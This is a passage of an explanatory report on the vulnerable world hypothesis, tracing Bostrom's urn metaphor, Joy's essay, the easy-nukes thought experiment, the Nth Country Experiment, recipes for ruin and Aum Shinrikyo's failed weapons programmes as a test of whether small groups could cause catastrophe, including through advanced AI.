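# The vulnerable world hypothesis: technologies that let small groups cause catastrophe, and whether advanced AI is one

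## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if people keep developing technology, they will eventually acquire capabilities that devastate civilization by default, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. The hypothesis comes up in debates about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, since each raises the worry that technology might one day enable a few people to kill on a mass scale.

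### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

Most of the balls so far have been white, and people are much better off for having drawn them. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom puts this down to luck, since he sees little sign that careful technology policy had anything to do with it. He also stresses that people cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

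Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, to include machines, scientific ideas, ways of organizing people, and ideologies. The clause "that invents it" limits the hypothesis to civilizations that destroy themselves with their own discoveries. European ships and weapons ruined many of the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but this doesn't count, because those peoples had not invented them.

Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is crude in some ways. The colour of each ball drawn from a plain urn is a complete surprise, whereas scientists often have some idea of what a line of research will turn up. To allow for this, he suggests imagining balls whose textures give clues to their colour. He also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that one discovery pulls out others. Finally, he replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once for money and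 fame, because a crowd finds it much harder than one person does to leave a suspicious ball alone.

### The exact claim

Stated loosely, the hypothesis is that "there is a black ball in the urn". More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the "devastation of civilization" extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

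The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism gets countries to solve problems they share, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
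3. Diverse motivations. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few actors, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would do things that destroy civilization even if it cost them dearly.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom uses it more broadly, to include states' inability to prevent all crime within their borders. Every state forbids murder, yet murders happen even in the best-run countries. A civilization can survive this as long as each murderer kills only a few people, but it might not survive murders at the same rate if each murderer could kill a city's population.

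Bostrom defines the other phrase, "devastation of civilization", as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. World output fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 were far below both thresholds.

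Bostrom deliberately set the threshold very high but well below human extinction. Many people have good reason to fear the remedies he considers, chiefly intense surveillance and something like world government. He wanted a threshold at which a reasonable person who dislikes both might accept them anyway, and he thinks a disaster far short of extinction would be enough. He mentions but sets aside a stricter version of the hypothesis, which would require an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Under the economic half of the threshold, a lasting collapse counts even if comparatively few people die in it.

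### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. If there is a fair chance that the world is vulnerable, any judgement about technology policy should take that chance into account.

The obvious evidence against a black ball is that people have been inventing things for a very long time and are still here. A simple calculation gives a rough sense of how strong that evidence is. Suppose people have made *n* draws from the urn without a black ball, and that they began by treating every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the next *m* draws are also safe is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). This is close to certainty for the next draw, but about one half for the next *n* draws, which would be as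 many inventions again as in all of history. The one half is not a literal estimate, because the starting assumption gives a lot of weight to black balls being common and inventions are not random draws from a fixed stock. Still, a safe record is much stronger evidence that the next invention will be safe than that all later ones will be.

The clean record also calls for caution because people can only observe a history in which they survived. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that human survival does not seem to rule out a physical process that sterilizes a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years or so. Earth could have been extremely lucky, and only lucky places would contain observers. The same reasoning applies to a black ball that kills everybody. It applies much less to a disaster that kills 15% of people, the threshold Bostrom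 chose, because the other 85% would remember it. The clean record therefore does carry some weight at that threshold.

Bostrom also does not claim that civilization is doomed. The hypothesis makes an exception for a world that leaves the semi-anarchic condition in the right way, which could go on inventing safely even if the urn were full of black balls. What such a world would look like and whether anyone should want to live in it are separate questions, and Bostrom offers no overall verdict on them.

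### Four types of vulnerability

A technology could devastate civilization by quite different routes, and Bostrom sorts them into four types.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials.

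In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have both the ability and the incentive to cause devastation. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a Cold War in which each side could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and come through relatively unharmed. Two governments that both wanted peace might still have gone to war because each feared that the other was about to attack.

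In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe without any powerful actor. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. Ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing would then raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius, and no single emitter could cause or prevent the rise.

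Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that people acting responsibly set off by accident. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets". A strangelet is a lump of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Physicists once had to consider whether a particle collider might produce one that converted ordinary matter, and eventually the whole Earth, into strange matter. Tegmark and Bostrom describe how fears of this kind about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, led to a detailed technical report. Analysis gives such an event a negligible chance, and if it happened, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the analysis.

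Type-1 differs from both kinds of Type-2 in who causes the damage. In Type-2 cases, normal people cause it for normal reasons, such as profit or self-defence. In Type-1 cases, it comes from the very few people who would choose to cause a catastrophe. Suppose only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would ever choose to. A handful of governments having that ability would not be very alarming, but if everyone had it, about eight thousand people would choose to use it.

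Artificial intelligence can fall under more than one type. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, under Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks, even though nobody involved wants a catastrophe. AI could also contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability if it gave small groups destructive skills they would otherwise lack. The rest of this report covers that second possibility and Type-1 vulnerabilities in general.

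### The Type-1 argument as four conditions

For Bostrom, how easy a technology must make it to cause harm before it creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how severe the harm is. A vulnerability can arise when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, because so many people will cause it, or when extreme harm is only moderately easy to cause, because one success is enough. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it is a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, making it is more than easy enough for the world to count as vulnerable.

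His definition packs several claims into one sentence. Pulled apart, they make four conditions:

1. The technology is destructive enough. Its uses, whether one or many, add up to the devastation of civilization.
2. Small groups can get it and use it.
3. Some of the people who can use it are willing to.
4. No defence or prevention stops them in time.

All four conditions must hold at once. An ordinary computer virus around 2000 easily met the second and third, since plenty of people could write one and some did, but it fell far short of the first. Nuclear weapons meet the first, but no small group has managed to build one. A sceptic can therefore challenge the argument by disputing any one of the conditions, and anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe can try to block any one of them. Even strong evidence for one condition does not establish the conclusion. For example, showing that some pathogen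 could kill a billion people leaves open who could make it, who would want to, and what would happen next.

A mathematical model shows how the conditions interact. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) estimates how long civilizations survive once they have a technology that can end them. It assumes that the technology always works once triggered, so it takes the first condition as given. In the model, *E* is the number of entities that have, or could acquire, everything needed to use the technology from start to finish. *P* is the chance that a given entity triggers it for any reason, including by accident. The model represents better defences as a lower *E*.

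If each of *E* entities independently has a yearly chance *P* of destroying civilization, the probability that civilization survives *t* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *t*. If *P* is one in a million, the risk to civilization is about one in a thousand a year with a thousand entities and 63% a year with a million. The risk grows because more entities have access, even though none of them has become more dangerous. This is why the second condition gets so much attention in the debates about AI.

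The calculation's reliability depends on its assumptions, and *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* acknowledges that a real civilization's defences, population and political stability would change over time, as would the spread of the technology. An average value of *P* can also mislead. The model includes the extreme case of a person who acquires the skills in order to end civilization. That person's *P* is 1, and one such person is enough, however peaceful everyone else may be. Access and willingness are therefore not really independent, because people who want to do terrible things may seek the means, although they may also be bad at finding them.

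### How a vulnerability opens and closes

The fourth condition ends with the words "in time", and timing is important to the argument. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause destruction. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage within acceptable limits, or when civilization loses the ability to cause the destruction. Losing that ability may not be enough if people have already stockpiled finished weapons, because the danger would outlast the knowledge of how to make them. If protection is impossible and civilization keeps the ability, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

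Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from what he calls stabilization. A stabilized world still contains the dangerous technology and has no defence against its effects, but its policing or international order has changed enough to prevent anyone from using it. These measures must be maintained for as long as the vulnerability lasts, whereas a closed vulnerability needs no further attention.

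How long a vulnerability stays open matters as much as the size of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, the total risk is 19% over two years and 88% over twenty. Two technologies that are equally destructive and equally easy to obtain could therefore pose very different risks if a defence against one arrives sooner.

### Bill Joy's essay of 2000

The worry about small groups is older than its current name. Bill Joy, a computer designer who was then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, expressed it in a famous *Wired* article in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics.

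Joy's essay includes all four conditions, though it does not list them. On access, he contrasted these technologies with twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. The new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, and he coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe this. His argument about destructiveness relied on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a tiny robot that copies itself can become many. For willingness, he pointed to Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, and remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

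Joy's treatment of defence is the weakest part of his argument. He argued that nobody could build shields against these technologies soon enough, and that the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He had some grounds for this with nanotechnology, where the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of artificial immune system for the biosphere, which might have attacked the life it was meant to protect. Joy then extended the conclusion to genetic engineering in a sentence or two, but it is hard to see why it should hold for defences such as better ventilation.

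Having ruled out defence, he saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, by which he meant that humanity should agree not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, and by the 1972 and 1993 treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. He conceded that compliance would be much harder to check for the new technologies. Companies were developing them for profit, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary commercial work on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy.

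Some of Joy's forecasts have aged badly. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but more than 25 years later nobody has built the general-purpose machines he had in mind. His underlying fear has lasted better. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported on *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long warning about AI by the head of one of the companies building it. According to the summary *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, the essay's section on destructive misuse is titled "A surprising and terrible empowerment". The phrase comes from Joy, who wrote of the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

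Bostrom mostly generalized Joy's argument. Joy's case rests on three named technologies, whereas a black ball could come from any field, including one that nobody has thought of yet. The technology need not self-replicate, since hundreds of people who have never met could devastate civilization by destroying one city each. Bostrom's typology also separates three dangers that Joy had not distinguished: small groups, arms races and accidents. Bostrom rejects relinquishment as a general answer, though he favours holding back particular lines of research. Stopping technology altogether would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He looks for a general answer in changing the world order instead.

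Bostrom's hypothesis is harder to check than Joy's dated predictions because it gives no date and names no technology. No single failed prediction, including those about nanotechnology, counts for much against it. The four conditions are easier to test, because for any particular technology one can ask who has tried to use it, what they managed to do, and what stopped them.

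## Nuclear weapons: what if they had been easy to make?

The American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles together peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, which Bostrom considers more than enough to devastate civilization. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. The first of the four conditions therefore holds, at least for a large arsenal, but the second has not held for about eighty years. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment changes one fact of physics so that the second holds too.

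### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed him so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one.

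In this imaginary history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. If he asks them to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen. If he explains, more people will know the secret. Meanwhile nuclear physics keeps advancing, so any inventive science student could soon come up with an idea that took a genius in 1933.

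Szilard then recruits Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and they persuade President Roosevelt that the danger is serious. The real American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, but in Bostrom's version it tries to ban nuclear physics outside high-security laboratories. Politicians and judges are hard to persuade, because the government cannot explain the ban without giving away the secret. Even if the ban is approved, groups of physicists barred from their work try to guess what could be so dangerous. Some work it out and tell their colleagues to show that they know, or publish it because they think the ban is wrong. Spies carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway.

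A secret like this is very hard to keep once many people know it. If 100 people know it and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, it has a 37% chance of lasting the year. With 1,000 people, the chance is about one in 23,000. Bostrom gives the real example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that decided in the late 1970s to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy protected the makers of these weapons from public scrutiny.

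Once secrecy fails, the government can only restrict the materials. It could not realistically get rid of metal. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Politicians would probably be willing to try this only after bombs had destroyed several cities. Bostrom imagines people abandoning the cities and living without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, with anyone caught with forbidden materials executed on the spot. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb anymore, and the danger returns whenever civilization recovers enough to make sheet glass.

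Bostrom's account of how secrecy and confiscation would fail is convincing because it relies on ordinary problems and doesn't require anyone to be especially foolish. His claim that many cities would be destroyed is less certain because it depends on how many people would use such a bomb, which can't be determined from physics.

### How easy and how destructive

Bostrom varies the story to find the point at which the world becomes vulnerable. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world is definitely vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", a five-person team spends a year making one bulky device. This might not be enough to make the world vulnerable, but it would still make a well-resourced terrorist organization much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the team's year of work instead produces a biological agent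 that kills billions, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

Dividing Bostrom's threshold of about 1.23 billion deaths by the deaths per attack gives the number of attacks needed to reach it. If one in a million people with access carries out a successful attack, multiplying that number by a million gives how many people must have access. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure.

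| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | People with access needed, if one in a million attacks successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,300 | 12.3 billion, more than are alive |
| 1 million | 1,230 | 1.23 billion |
| 100 million | about 12 | about 12 million |
| 1.23 billion or more | 1 | 1 million |

The first row describes a weapon roughly on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. At this rate of use, deaths alone would not reach the threshold even if everyone alive could make such a weapon. With a weapon that kills 100 million people, deaths would reach the threshold if a group about the size of Belgium's population had access. In the last row, a million people with access would produce one attack on average, with a 63% chance of at least one.

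The table leaves out how people would react. After the first few explosions many would leave the cities, so later bombs would kill fewer people. But abandoned cities produce very little, and Bostrom also counts a lasting fall of more than half in world output as devastation. Easy nukes might therefore meet his economic criterion long before the 1,230th explosion. Governments facing a long series of attacks could at least learn from the early ones, whereas prevention has to work the first time against a weapon that kills billions at once.

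### The Nth Country Experiment

The real bomb was much harder to make than Bostrom's imaginary one. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how much of the difficulty was a matter of knowledge. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might get the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to know if "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could use unclassified information alone to produce a credible design for a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes this question from the official report.

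According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published sources and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. They still needed security clearances, because American law made any weapon design they produced secret from the start. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, since the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal whether they were on the right track.

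The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it lasted until April 1967 and took about three person-years. It might have gone faster if the physicists had chosen what they considered the easier of two kinds of bomb. They thought the harder kind had more potential and was a more interesting problem.

According to the National Security Archive, the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. A State Department notice called the result a "workable" design. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the official report, told the two remaining physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

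Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, is much more doubtful in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He points out that censors removed the parts of the report that should show whether the design would have worked. In the remaining fragments, two reviewers from the laboratory wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. He also notes that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against thousands of test explosions, which the three physicists could not do. His hunch is that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

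Wellerstein's caution seems right. Frank's remark is a recollection from decades later, and "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" could cover a wide range of yields. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary people, since Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Still, they got a long way by reading in libraries. They knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody at Los Alamos had known for certain during the war, and they had twenty years of published research to draw on. By the mid-1960s, a government that relied only on keeping the design secret would have been taking a big risk.

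### The material was the barrier

Designing a bomb is a small part of making one. The design in the Livermore report took three physicists and a library. An appendix to the report estimates what an Nth country would need to make a few weapons a year, and it calls producing the plutonium "the major expense". The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build (very roughly $600 million in today's money) and another $10 million or so a year to run, and they would employ several hundred people.

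The first nuclear weapons were expensive because fissile material, meaning material whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction, is hard to make, not because of the energy they release. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. One large American bomb, the B83, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including its development. By contrast, the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion. Bostrom calls the difficulty of making fissile material luck, since nobody arranged it and nobody in 1933 could have known about it.

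Fissile material is still the main barrier, as the National Security Archive says. The plants that make it are large and therefore hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material, and states that have the weapons guard their own stocks. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the material as only "somewhat well controlled" by the nuclear powers. Another obstacle is the practical skill that scholars call tacit knowledge. Frank argued that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because most of what weapon designers know comes from doing the work and having senior colleagues check it.

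These protections work much better against people who want to make fissile material than against people who steal or buy it. A terrorist group with a stolen supply would not need a reactor, and it might accept a small, unreliable bomb that no army would want. Peter Zimmerman, a former chief scientist of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the arms-control writer Jeffrey Lewis estimated in 2006 that a terrorist bomb project could cost as little as $5.4 million, including the uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History contrasts this estimate with the scepticism of John Mueller of the Cato Institute, who points out that al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction. The estimate is useful mainly because it shows that cost would be a weak barrier if uranium were for sale, though it doesn't address whether anyone would sell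 it.

A small group could also take over weapons that a state has built. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases", from which leaders could authorize a launch. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote, along with Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, authority to launch American weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. The second condition has therefore come closer to holding than one would expect from the small number of nuclear states.

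Even so, a scarce material is much easier to control than a secret. Guards can count it and notice when some is missing. If it is stolen, only the group that has it can use it to make a weapon, whereas a published secret is available to everyone able to use it and can't be taken back. Easy nukes are frightening because knowledge is the only scarce ingredient, which is also what Joy feared about genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

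### Whether easier routes exist

Bostrom's thought experiment shows what a black ball would do, but it isn't evidence that the urn contains one. The fact that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make is also very little evidence about whether another dangerous technology will be easy to make.

The history of nuclear physics shows how badly experts can misjudge what nature allows. Rutherford missed the possibility of useful nuclear energy. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Other physicists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would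 not set fire to the atmosphere, and Nielsen says he is glad that physicists got this calculation right rather than the one for Castle Bravo.

Nielsen calls simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways of causing catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin". In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, build a device that destroys the world. He found that people's guesses vary enormously. Many cannot imagine that such a recipe exists, while quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge of the history of technology find it plausible. The opposing view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, holds that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in a world as loosely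 governed as this one.

One argument for a friendly world is that enormous destruction needs an enormous source of energy, which a teenager would not have. But a process that spreads by itself can use energy already there, as a match does in a dry forest. Another argument is that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen tests this on ice-nine, an imaginary form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches and could freeze the oceans. The water in the real oceans has been moving about at random for billions of years without producing it, so ice-nine is very unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years. This is much weaker evidence that nobody could design it, because random motion has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, and someone who understood water well would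 know where to look among the rest.

Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with a hidden vulnerability. Its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating, and its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires. The inhabitants may never have seen a fire, and the idea of one spreading across the planet would seem absurd to them. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could start such a fire. Nielsen admits he has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

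These examples are a good reply to anyone who says that recipes for ruin are impossible, but they do not show that one is likely. A recipe for ruin must be at once hugely destructive, cheap, made from things nobody can control, and hard to defend against. Nuclear fission is hugely destructive but depends on a rare material. Anyone can start a fire cheaply, but people have learned to live with fire. According to Nielsen's 2026 essay, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, on things such as safer materials and detection. The way people adapted to fire also supports Nielsen's current view that whether recipes for ruin exist depends partly on accidents of history, such as which diseases people's immune systems can already fight. The same invention might therefore ruin one civilization but only inconvenience another. Nielsen previously thought that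 the existence of such recipes depended only on the laws of physics and the current level of technology.

The question is also unusually hard to settle with evidence. The most convincing proof that a recipe for ruin exists would be the recipe itself, and nobody responsible would publish it or even try to find it. The lack of a public example is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be in most fields. But a sceptic can fairly reply that people could make the same argument even if no recipe existed. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual way and that people mostly judge it by intuitions from their own fields. His own intuition is that recipes for ruin probably exist, which deserves some weight because he is a physicist who has thought hard about the question.

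### What a safe century proves

The plainest evidence left for a friendly world is that civilization has survived a century of inventing powerful technologies. The usual reply, as with the whole history of invention, is that only survivors can look back on it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explains this with a simple model. Suppose a past catastrophe had probability *P* of happening, and humans had probability *Q* of surviving it. Among the possible histories that still contain humans, the share that include the catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, that share is only about 9%. People who took their past as a fair sample would think the danger much smaller than it was.

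Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this reasoning to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They conclude that people systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that leave no observers. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes the claims that philosophers and scientists have based on this idea. There is a simple case for counting survival as evidence. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe or to be so dangerous that it had a 50% chance of ending in the last century. Our survival then makes the safe world twice as likely as the dangerous one, because we were certain to survive in the safe world. Anyone who thinks survival is not evidence has to explain why this ordinary reasoning fails when the evidence is one's own existence.

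It matters little who is right about catastrophes at Bostrom's threshold, because most people would survive one. If each person had an 85% chance of surviving (*Q* = 0.85), a catastrophe with a true probability of 50% would appear in 46% of the histories a survivor could remember. The past century is therefore evidence that none of the technologies that have spread widely so far is a black ball as Bostrom defines it.

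It is much weaker evidence about technologies that nobody has developed yet, because each new science lets inventors deliberately look for things that nobody could look for before. Chemists could have gone on making new explosives for centuries without learning anything about fission.

In his 2026 essay, Nielsen suggests asking how vulnerable the world is rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could kill on a huge scale but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, although maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nuclear weapons made the world far more vulnerable in those sixty years, but the power to use them stayed with a few governments, in large part because fissile material is scarce.

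## Aum Shinrikyo and the people who would use such a weapon

Fissile material is scarce, so no small group has had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The third condition, that some of the people able to use a catastrophic technology would be willing to, therefore needs a different test. The best available is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent several years in the 1990s trying to make weapons of mass destruction. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted to hurry the end of the world. But it failed at most of what it tried, and people still disagree about whether its intentions or its incompetence is the better guide to what future groups will do.

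### From yoga studio to doomsday cult

Most of what outsiders know about Aum's biological weapons comes from its own members. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

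The founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. He attracted people who felt that their lives lacked purpose, and some of the earliest became his inner circle. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

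Asahara's prophecies grew more dangerous. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. Later he taught that nobody could avert it and that only cult members would survive. Finally he taught that the cult should bring it about by attacking people. This last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

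By then the cult had already killed people. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid attention from the authorities. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. Some months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave.

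About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons plants, and many of them probably didn't know what the plants were for. A few people willing to commit mass murder can therefore use the labour of many others who would never agree to it.

### What the cult made

Some of Aum's projects were absurd. Members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for the design of an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Others were more practical, such as buying assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

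The biological programme was serious but unsuccessful. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely potent natural poison, and the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 1990 members released liquid meant to contain the toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police noticed nothing. In 1993 the cult released what it hoped was anthrax in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack.

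Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and used it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the deaths from the two attacks at 20. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives 14 deaths and 50 severe injuries, and suggests that a more competent attack might have killed hundreds or even thousands.

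Even thousands of deaths would be far below Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity. Successful biological attacks would not have reached it either, because neither anthrax nor botulinum poisoning normally spreads from person to person. Aum never came close to having a black ball, so it is evidence only about willingness to use one. Bostrom uses it this way, noting that both Aum and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. In Aum's case this is hard to dispute, since the cult repeatedly released material it hoped would kill large numbers of people.

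### Why a rich cult with scientists failed

Bleek thinks that if one obstacle had not stopped the biological programme, another would have. He thinks it most likely failed because the cult never had a harmful strain of either microbe. The cult's experts also had the wrong experience. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but he was trying to grow bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented his team's report. He thought trained chemists could get much further by following instructions.

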